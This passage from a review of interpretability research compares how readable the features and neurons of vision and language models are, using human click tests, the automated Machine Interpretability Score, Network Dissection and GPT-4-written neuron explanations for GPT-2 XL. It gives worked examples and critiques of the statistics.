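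The researchers call the score for clicks *localizability*. They compute a heatmap of the new photograph and find the percentile of the clicked pixel, meaning the share of pixels with a lower value. A click at the percentile of the heatmap's average value scores 0.5. The score falls linearly toward 0 for clicks at lower percentiles and rises linearly toward 1 for clicks at higher ones.

Suppose a feature responds to dog snouts, so most of the heatmap has low values and the average value is at the 70th percentile. A click on the cheek, at the 85th percentile, is halfway from 70 to 100 and scores 0.75. A click on the grass, at the 35th percentile, is halfway from 0 to 70 and scores 0.25. For a more diffuse feature whose average is at the 50th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile would score 0.85.

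Random clicking does not always average 0.5, the score Colin and colleagues describe as chance level. With the snout feature, 70 per cent of random clicks would land below the average, with a mean score of 0.25, and the other 30 per cent would have a mean score of 0.75, which gives 0.40 overall. For the diffuse feature, the overall figure is 0.50. The scoring is therefore somewhat stricter for features that respond to a small area. Models with such features still did better in the experiment, so the stricter scoring cannot explain their lead.

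Descriptions get two scores. *Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the feature's images. A version of CLIP, an image-and-text model, compares the description with a crop around the point of strongest activation in each of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions and images average 0.19 on this scale, and actual scores range from 0.13 to 0.35. *Agreement* uses a sentence-comparison model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

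To test comparable features in every model, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and chose the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 click trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, far more than the 84 units per network in the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues. Most features got only a few clicks, but a pilot had suggested that testing more features improves the estimate of a model's average faster than testing each one more often. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

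### Six vision transformers

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from category labels. The other four are *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. ViT-S has about 22 million parameters, and the image-processing parts of the other five have roughly 90 million each.

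The table gives the median scores. Its last two columns show the model's accuracy on ImageNet and how often it agrees with people about broad categories, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The figures in these two columns come from a conference abstract on the click experiment by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

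| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Match with human categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
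| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% | 40.8% |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement, so asking people how well they understand a feature is evidently a poor substitute for testing them.

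The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP moved ahead of ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind ViT-B. The plausibility result is more robust, since ViT-B ranked first and SigLIP last among the five models of that size each time the researchers repeated the scoring with one of six other image-and-text models.

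An automated test of similar models gave mixed results. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using three kinds of SAE and three image collections. On one measure, which is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble one another, the supervised ViT scored highest in all nine combinations of SAE and image collection. For another measure, a language model explained each feature from captions of image patches and then predicted the feature's activations from the explanation. On this measure, the supervised ViT came last in six combinations and first in only one. Captions lose much of what is in a picture, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect this rather than an unreadable feature. The tests with people are better evidence, but supervised models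 clearly do not lead on every measure.

It is also unclear why the foundation models did worse. Colin and colleagues suggest that they may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This resembles the far end of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien. The test may instead have favored the supervised models. They learned to sort images into labeled categories, and the researchers tested the layer just before the classifier, using features that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs. The researchers had to train a classifier on top of the foundation models afterwards. Supervised features might lose some of their advantage on images and tasks unrelated to ImageNet's categories.

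### One comparison of size

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only models in the study that differ in size and share a training method. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters, and its layers are twice as wide. People located its features better, by 5.7 points with the original heatmaps and 4.6 with the alternative ones. Their descriptions of these features also agreed slightly more but were no more plausible (0.273 against 0.274).

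This result is more encouraging for scale than anything in the nine-network study, but it comes from a single pair of models. ViT-B's SAE also had 7,680 features to ViT-S's 3,840, so the larger model's features may have been easier to find partly because a larger dictionary can separate concepts more finely. Differences in reconstruction quality or feature stability seem less likely to explain the gap. The two SAEs reconstructed their layers about equally well, and the gap remained when the researchers kept only features that reappeared in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

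The gain, if real, would not contradict the flat results for neurons, because a wider network's SAE features could improve while its neurons stayed as mixed as before.

The foundation models scored lower than the supervised ones despite training on far more images, which is evidence against a simple benefit from more data. However, the two groups also had different training objectives, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data. Colin and colleagues say that the gap between supervised and foundation models could persist or reverse at larger sizes. All the models in their study are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

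### Performance, locality and human categories

Colin and colleagues compared the three interpretability scores with performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labeling the regions of a scene, and telling which parts of an image belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations was statistically significant, and they concluded that interpretability is independent of performance.

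| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labeling regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping parts of objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across six data points has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between localizability and classification accuracy is −0.48, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.93 to 0.54. This range is consistent with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate benefit. Seven of the nine estimates are negative, but they are not independent, because they come from the same six models and the three interpretability scores are closely related.

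The paper describes its figures as Spearman correlations, which compare only the models' ranks. But the published scores give −0.48 only with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also uses the distances between scores. The Spearman correlation for the same scores is about −0.75, which is still not significant but looks less like independence. The results don't support the idea that more capable models have more readable features, and they leave open whether such models have less readable ones.

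The best predictor was *locality*, a measure of how far a feature's heatmap concentrates on a small part of the image. It correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement, all significant. This makes sense, because a viewer can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it is active on an animal's eye than when it is active across half the picture. The plausibility score uses crops around the hottest point, which could favor local features, but the models' scores barely changed when the researchers used whole images.

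DINOv2 and DINOv3 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher on localizability. The models differ in other ways too, so that training may not account for the whole gain. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can have more readable features without losing accuracy.

The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories. Researchers measure this by showing people three images and asking which is the odd one out. A coarse question might show a buffalo, a spider and some grass, while a fine one might include two species of butterfly. The more closely a model matched human answers to coarse questions, the more readable its features were, with correlations of 0.84 or 0.85 for all three interpretability scores. Readability had no clear relationship with matching human answers to fine questions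 or with attending to the same parts of an image as people do.

The evidence for human categories is weaker than the evidence for locality. A second set of coarse questions gave correlations of only 0.6 to 0.71, none significant. The 0.84 correlation for localizability drops to about 0.77 when computed by rank, and is no longer significant either. Colin and colleagues also tested many possible predictors on the same six models, so some correlations are likely to look strong by chance. The two predictors may reflect one underlying difference between the models, since locality and agreement with human categories could rise and fall together.

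Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), who created the second set of questions, also trained existing vision models to match human judgments in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. On coarse questions, the retrained models agreed with people 66 to 69 per cent of the time, more than people agreed with one another (62 per cent). Running the click task on such a model before and after retraining would show whether its features had become easier to read, which could settle whether human categories matter.

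### Neurons against dictionary features

The click and description tasks used only SAE features, so they cannot measure how much it matters to switch from neurons to features. An earlier study by the same group did compare neurons with learned patterns. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three online experiments with 481 people on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they learned a dictionary of ten patterns meant to separate the concepts the neuron mixes together, and kept the most frequent one. Participants then did the forced-choice task with either the neuron or the pattern.

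People did better with the dictionary patterns in every experiment, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is consistent with InceptionV1, where later layers have more polysemantic neurons. The patterns also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the gain in readability did not come from choosing patterns that had little effect.

One of the experiments addressed a weakness of the task. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the images that activate it most all show fish, and those that activate it least might all show dogs, so a participant can answer correctly by sorting animals without noticing the scales. The researchers tried to choose images that made this harder. Scores for neurons in the deepest layers then fell sharply, but the overall advantage of dictionary patterns did not change significantly. The researchers say that the control worked only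 in part and that the task is only a loose proxy for interpretability.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the same preference in a vision transformer. Its authors and 16 people from outside the field rated SAE features and neurons as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which was which. Both groups of raters scored the features higher in every layer. These ratings reflect how understandable something looks, and DINOv2's high confidence ratings are a reason not to rely on such judgments alone, but they agree with the forced-choice results.

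The choice of unit can change how networks rank. With neurons, people scored 76.2 per cent on ResNet-50 and 77.1 per cent on VGG16. With dictionary patterns, they scored 85.1 per cent on ResNet-50 and 81.5 per cent on VGG16. Colin and colleagues attribute this change to greater superposition in ResNet-50. In their explanation, its concepts are easier to recognize, but its neurons mix them more, so a test on neurons hides the difference. If they are right, the nine-network study may have missed differences between networks because it tested only neurons and channels.

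The difference favors ResNet-50, the smaller network. VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, more than five times as many, but ResNet-50 is deeper and more accurate. The comparison of AlexNet and InceptionV1 also favored the network with fewer parameters and better performance.

The new ranking of the networks is less certain than the advantage of dictionary patterns over neurons. The two networks' scores on dictionary patterns differ by 3.6 points, and people could still answer by elimination in this version of the task. The later control experiment found that elimination alone can create a 6.4-point gap between two networks' scores. That experiment did not include VGG16 or dictionary patterns.

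## Automated scores across hundreds of vision models

The nine-network study could have missed a gradual change with scale. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants in the forced-choice task with an image-similarity model and computed a *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS) for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks scored lower on average, though the differences are small and accuracy is not the same as size.

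### From image similarity to a score

The score relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, and its developers adjusted it to match people's judgments of similarity. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which ranges from −1 to 1.

In each trial, the computer compares both query images with all 18 reference images and averages each query's nine similarities to each set. The table shows this calculation for the earlier example of a unit that responds to dogs, using invented similarities.

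| Query image | Average similarity to the dogs | Average similarity to the food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier (activates the unit strongly) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Soup (activates it weakly) | 0.22 | 0.40 | −0.18 |

The gap between the two differences is 0.20 − (−0.18) = 0.38. The larger the gap, the easier the trial. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns the gap into a probability *p* of answering correctly, and the MIS is the average of this probability over 20 trials with different images:

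p = σ(α × gap)

MIS = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀) / 20

The constant α is 0.16. It is the only value Zimmermann and colleagues fitted, using 5 per cent of the units in the human data, so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as people's. But the formula as printed can't produce the scores they report. The gap can't exceed 4, so multiplying it by 0.16 would limit the score to about 0.65, yet some groups of units average 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 gives values in the reported range, so that is presumably what the researchers did. The dog unit then scores σ(0.38 / 0.16) = 0.91 on this trial. A gap of 0.05 would give 0.58, and no gap would give 0.50, the same as guessing.

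The sigmoid also compresses differences between units that are already easy. Raising the gap from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 0.14 to the score, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.02. A network's average MIS therefore depends much more on its worst units than on its best ones.

### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the MIS with the existing human scores. The correlation was 0.98 across models (0.94 by rank) and 0.80 across single units. The unit-level correlation is close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human scores allows.

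The correlation across models is little help in deciding whether the MIS can rank networks with similar scores. It uses 14 data points from nine models, because two of the models had been tested in several settings. The human scores in the plot extend down to around 0.6, although all nine networks scored about 80 per cent on the standard task with photographs. Much of the correlation therefore probably comes from the difference between hard and easy versions of the task. LPIPS, an older similarity measure, did equally well across models, with a correlation of 0.98, even though it is a much weaker measure across units, where it correlated with human scores at only about 0.5.

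In a second check, the researchers computed the MIS for the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then had 236 participants judge these units. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring units. The correlation between the MIS and human scores was 0.85.

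This is good evidence that the MIS identifies very readable and very unreadable units in advance. It is weaker evidence for units in the middle, because choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get. The test also covers only two convolutional networks, while the survey applies the score to many designs that no participant has seen.

### The 835-model survey

On average, scoring all of a model's units takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that doing the whole survey with people would have cost more than a billion dollars. Nearly all the models come from timm, a public library of image networks, and all were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They range from about a million parameters to about 350 million, the size of ConvNeXt-XL. This range is much wider than in the nine-network study, but the largest model is still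 far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The survey scored all units outside each network's first and last layers, except those whose activation never changes, so the way the nine-network human study sampled units can't explain GoogLeNet's lead. GoogLeNet also stayed ahead of the other eight networks from that study when the researchers took query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations instead of the extremes.

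More accurate models tended to have lower average MIS. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS is −0.54 (−0.59 by rank) in the paper's figure, but −0.5 (−0.55 by rank) in its text. In either case, accuracy accounts for only 25 to 30 per cent of the variation in average MIS between models. Many of the 835 models are closely related, such as the same architecture trained in slightly different ways, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated models would.

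The researchers list the models that offer the best combinations of accuracy and readability, meaning that no other model in the survey beats them on both. Some of them are:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

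Scores in the last column must fall as accuracy rises, because the list leaves out any model that another one beats on both measures. The ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet but scores only 0.007 lower, so a network can become much better at classifying photographs with almost no loss on this measure. The loss is larger at the top of the accuracy range.

Most of the difference between models comes from their least readable units. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every network, no doubt partly because the sigmoid leaves little room above that, but the 5th percentile varies far more than the average does. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two groups. The larger group looks like the units of an ordinary network, and the smaller group scores just above 0.5, where the images provide almost no help. If a tenth of a network's units score 0.52 and the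 rest score 0.90, the average is 0.86, which is enough to move a network from near the top of the survey to around the middle.

The four models with the widest spread are three versions of ResMLP and one of GMixer, which use fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. Their unreadable units may therefore come from this unusual design and have little to do with accuracy or size.

### Accuracy is not size

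Zimmermann and colleagues report how the MIS varies with accuracy, but not with the number of parameters. The most accurate models in a library like timm tend to be larger, but they also tend to have newer designs and more training data. The negative correlation could come from any of these. The researchers also checked the resolution of the input images and found no influence.

The survey includes more than fifteen versions of the standard ResNet-50, which have the same architecture but different training recipes or data. The paper doesn't report whether the more accurate versions score lower. If they do, size cannot be the reason. It also doesn't report a comparison of small and large models from one family trained in the same way, which would test the effect of size more directly.

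The paper includes one experiment in which accuracy changes while size stays fixed. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed the MIS after each one. The score was above chance before training, rose to about 0.93 after one epoch, and then declined over the rest of training while accuracy kept improving. A network's units can therefore become less readable as it gets more accurate, even if its size doesn't change.

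Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, for colours or basic shapes, because these give quick gains, and later replaces them with complex detectors that are harder for people to understand. For example, blue in an image makes a fish more likely, so a blue detector is useful early on. They looked at the images for several units whose scores had dropped sharply and found that the early versions responded to obvious visual properties and the later ones to something less clear. They chose these units for their large drops, so the examples only illustrate the hypothesis and are not a test of it.

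Superposition is another possible explanation. The network has a fixed number of units, so if it learns more concepts as training goes on, each unit has to represent more of them. Comparing SAE features from early and late in training could help distinguish the two explanations. If single concepts become more complex, the late features should be harder to read, just as the late units are. But an SAE should still find readable features if the units only mix more concepts and the SAE can separate them. The paper reports no such comparison, and its evidence comes from a single run of one network.

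Both versions of the study show the early peak and the long decline in that run, but they differ on which layers account for the jump in the first epoch. The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), attributed the jump mainly to the last normalization layer in each of the network's blocks. The final version attributes it to later layers in general.

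### Wider layers

Superposition theory predicts that each unit in a wider layer represents fewer features. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by measuring each layer's width relative to other layers of the same type in its network. They sorted convolutional and fully connected layers into five groups by relative width and found a correlation of 0.94 between width and average MIS. They take this as a hint that widening a model's layers, instead of adding more, could make it more interpretable.

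The correlation of 0.94 is across five group averages, which hide most of the variation between layers. Across single layers the correlation is 0.26, so relative width accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. For batch normalization layers, which rescale a preceding layer's output, the correlation is 0.41 across groups and 0.06 across single layers.

Wide layers also tend to come late in a convolutional network, and depth correlates with the MIS somewhat more strongly than width does, at 0.38 across single convolutional and fully connected layers. Scores start high, dip in the first fifth of the network, then rise steadily and fall again in the last tenth. The researchers mention depth as a possible confounder but don't separate its effect from that of width.

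Relative width also can't measure the growth that matters most here, because doubling the width of every layer in a network would leave each layer's relative width unchanged. The result is about why some layers of a network are more readable than others, and it leaves open whether a wider network is more readable than a narrow one. ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 give a more direct comparison. They rank next to each other by MIS among the nine networks from the human study, with the wider one just behind on the standard queries and just ahead on the less extreme ones.

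### SAE features on the same score

The MIS can score any direction in a layer, including SAE features. Zimmermann and colleagues trained two types of SAE on one layer of GoogLeNet and found no systematic difference between them. Neither type clearly improved on the layer's original units, but those units already averaged 0.912, which leaves little room for improvement on a score that flattens near its maximum.

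In a less readable layer of ResNet-50, by contrast, units averaged 0.854, while SAEs with ten times as many features scored up to 0.922. The lowest-scoring SAE (0.892) was the one that kept the most features active at once. The gain over units agrees with the tests in which people preferred dictionary patterns to neurons, and it suggests that the size of the gain depends on how mixed the original units are. One layer from each of two networks is too little to show whether the gain grows with scale.

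### What the score inherits from the human task

People can solve the forced-choice task by elimination, and the MIS formula also gives credit for elimination. In the dog example, the gap of 0.38 is the sum of two parts. The terrier is 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23 more similar to the dogs than the soup is, and the soup is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 more similar to the food than the terrier is. If the dog photographs were replaced by images equally similar to both queries, those images would reveal nothing about what activates the unit. The first part would be zero, but the second would still give a score of σ(0.15 / 0.16) = 0.72.

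*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. The MIS does not subtract such a baseline. Averages in the 835-model survey span only about 11 points, so if elimination works better on some networks than on others, it could explain part of the ranking and perhaps part of the relationship with accuracy.

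The researchers could easily compute a baseline for every model without participants by rerunning the score with uninformative references in place of the strongly activating ones. Until someone does this, the survey is better evidence of how people would perform on the forced-choice task than of how well they would understand the units.

The MIS also rewards matches that people may be unable to put into words. The untrained ResNet-50, for example, has learned nothing, but its units seem to depend heavily on colour, so their top images look alike and the score is above chance. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that training networks to do well on the MIS could produce high scores while the units remain obscure.

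### Counting units that match a label

An older approach is to check whether a unit matches a concept that people have already named. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact region of the image that contains the concept.

For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image positions. The regions above this level form the unit's mask. The overlap score for a concept is the area that the mask shares with the concept's labelled regions, divided by the total area that either covers. If a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the dog regions cover 3,000 and they share 400, the score is 400 / 3,600 = 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the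 score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, but even the ResNet units they show as examples on the project page score only between 0.09 and 0.29. They report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

People agree with the automatic labels more often in late layers than in early ones. For AlexNet, raters judged the label a good description for 71 per cent of the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, but for only 37 per cent in the first. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that 55 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer respond to colours or textures, while 114 of the 194 in the last layer respond to objects.

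Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. Because the next layer can undo the rotation, the network's classifications did not change, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Single units in this layer therefore correspond to human concepts far more than random directions do, and two networks with identical accuracy can differ greatly in how readable their units are.

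Bau and colleagues compare networks by counting the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in a layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The error rates below come from Zhou, Bau and colleagues' 2017 talk on *Network Dissection*.

| Network | Rank by distinct concepts | Recognition error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 4.4% | about 60 million |
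| VGG-16 | 2 | 8.5% | about 138 million |
| GoogLeNet | 3 | 7.8% | about 7 million |
| AlexNet | 4 | 15.3% | about 60 million |

The order roughly follows accuracy, except that VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are swapped. It does not follow size, since ResNet-152 and AlexNet have about the same number of parameters but are at opposite ends. The MIS survey found the reverse relationship with accuracy, with GoogLeNet ranked above every version of VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

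The two measures can disagree because one is a count and the other an average, so a larger network can have more readable units even if they make up a smaller share of the total. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. If 40 per cent of AlexNet's units each detected a different concept, the count would be 102. ResNet-152 would need only 10 per cent to reach 205. If its other 90 per cent were unreadable, they would lower an average over all units but not the count.

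The two measures also treat repetition and unnamed concepts differently. Ten dog detectors add only one concept to Network Dissection's count, but all ten raise the average MIS. A unit that responds to a distinctive pattern with no label in the collection adds nothing to the count but may still have a high MIS. Network Dissection measures how much of a fixed human vocabulary a layer covers, whereas the MIS estimates how easily a person could match images for a typical unit.

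### Readable neurons and correct answers

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single labels to logical combinations of them. The method starts with the best single concepts and adds others with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the combinations that overlap best with the neuron's mask. One neuron that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the 512 neurons and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination and that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

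They then measured how often the network was right on the inputs that activated each neuron. Accuracy tended to be higher for better-explained neurons, with a correlation of 0.31. This does not contradict the MIS survey, which compares whole networks rather than neurons within one network. A more accurate network may have a larger share of unreadable neurons and still do best on images that activate its readable ones. Neither result involves a change in network size.

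The correlation was −0.60 in a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas found neurons in this network that followed crude rules, such as favouring "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Such neurons are easy to explain because their rules are simple, but the rules are often wrong because the task requires more than spotting words. The network was therefore less accurate on inputs that activated its most readable neurons.

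## Automated explanations of language-model neurons

Network Dissection and its extension by Mu and Andreas can describe a neuron only with concepts listed in advance, and no list covers everything that text can be about. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for a list by having one language model describe another's neurons in ordinary English. The researchers, then at OpenAI, applied the method to every neuron in the fully connected layers of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Most of the explanations predicted the neurons' activity poorly, and the method did worse on larger models.

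### From excerpts to a score

The method uses three models. The *subject model* contains the neurons to be explained, the *explainer* writes the explanations, and the *simulator* uses them to predict the neurons' activations. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

The researchers first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model, about 3.8 million tokens in total, and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest single activations. These details come from Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*; Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, instead give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. GPT-4 received the chosen excerpts as a list, with one token per line and the neuron's activation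 beside it, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.

To test the phrase, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 with new excerpts but no activations, and had it predict the activation at each token. The *explanation score* is the correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the predictions are useless.

Neuron 546 in the first layer of GPT-2 XL is an easy case. Lee and colleagues tried several versions of the explainer's instructions, and the explanations they show for this neuron are nearly identical. One is "words related to retail and stores". Suppose the simulator gets this explanation and a new sentence about a retailer. The activations below are invented.

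| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| retailer | 8 | 8 |
| told | 0 | 0 |
| customers | 0 | 5 |
| its | 0 | 0 |
| shops | 6 | 8 |
| would | 0 | 0 |
| close | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.88. The simulator predicted that the neuron would respond to "customers", which was reasonable because the word relates to retail, but the neuron did not. Without that one error, the score would be 0.99. Overestimating "shops" lowers the score very little, and doubling every prediction would not change it, because correlation does not depend on scale.

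A good prediction of a neuron's activations might still miss whatever matters to the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues therefore also used *ablation scoring*, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the subject model's output probabilities moved. They compared this with the effect of replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

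ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the average)

If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.02 and the average shifts it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This calculation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" also considers whether an explanation could score well by passing information to the simulator in a form that people cannot read. This seems not to have been a serious problem, since people tended to prefer higher-scoring explanations.

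### Which text to score on

A neuron is inactive on most tokens, so its score depends heavily on the choice of text. Random text is the fairest sample of the neuron's ordinary behaviour, but a small sample may contain nothing that activates it. If a neuron responds to one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 3 per cent chance of including one. Without such a token, the real activations are flat, and the correlation is either undefined or determined by tiny fluctuations.

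Using top-activating text solves this problem but makes it harder to detect an explanation that is too broad. If the explanation for neuron 546 were "words related to business", it might score well on passages about shops. Its mistakes would show up in ordinary passages about banks or factories, where the simulator would predict activity but the neuron would not activate.

Bills and colleagues therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, which use both kinds of text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the scores released for GPT-2 XL use ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Half of the scoring text therefore comes from the extreme end of the neuron's range, as in the forced-choice task with images. Top-and-random scores are higher than scores on random text, and the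 two are not comparable.

### Scores in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of them had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 in the released data. Both counts are well under 1 per cent of the total. OpenAI adds that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting.

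A typical neuron scores far lower. Lee and colleagues drew neurons evenly from all 48 layers and repeated the procedure with GPT-4 as the explainer and a weaker model, a version of GPT-3.5, as the simulator. The average score was 0.12. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the predictions account for, which is between 1 and 2 per cent at a score of 0.12, compared with 64 per cent at 0.8.

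Scores for single neurons are also quite noisy. Lee and colleagues took a second sample from neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. With the same explainer and the original instructions, these averaged 0.23. The weaker simulator probably accounts for some of the drop. Some must also come from selecting high-scoring neurons, because a score based on ten excerpts can be high by chance, and such scores tend to fall on a new test.

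OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. People can therefore explain a neuron better than its automated score indicates, so a low score is partly a failure of the method.

The other comparison was with a token lookup table, which uses no explanation. The table stores the neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that value wherever the token appears. It would do well on neuron 546 if the neuron responds to "shops" in every context, but badly on a neuron that responds to a word only in certain sentences. Bills and colleagues used baselines of this kind to find neurons that depend on context, including some that respond to similes. They also had GPT-4 write explanations from the top entries of the lookup table instead of from whole excerpts.

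### Lower scores in larger models

Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores fell as the subject model grew. Atkinson and Feucht call the effect significant and write that the scores "plummet". OpenAI's summary says that the technique works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain".

This result shows a clearer trend than the tests on image networks, where larger models were mostly neither more nor less interpretable. But the explanation score is more demanding than the forced-choice task, in which participants only have to match images. It requires describing a neuron's behavior in words, then predicting its activations token by token from that description alone. The score can fall in a larger model because the neurons are different or because either of these steps works less well.

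Larger GPT-2 models have both more layers and wider layers. The smallest has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and GPT-2 XL has four times as many layers, each about twice as wide. A fall in the average score across such models could come from the added depth, from what the wider layers represent, or from both.

### More late layers

Scores in GPT-2 XL generally decline from the early layers to the late ones. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are in the first few layers, with a peak in the second. If neurons in late layers are harder to explain and larger models have more of these layers, the average score will fall with model size even if no single layer's score does.

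A model's average explanation score can fall as layers are added, even if its early layers stay equally readable. Suppose, using invented scores, that neurons average 0.30 in the first 12 layers of any model and 0.10 in every later layer. A model with 12 layers then averages 0.30, one with 24 layers averages 0.20, and one with 48 layers averages 0.15.

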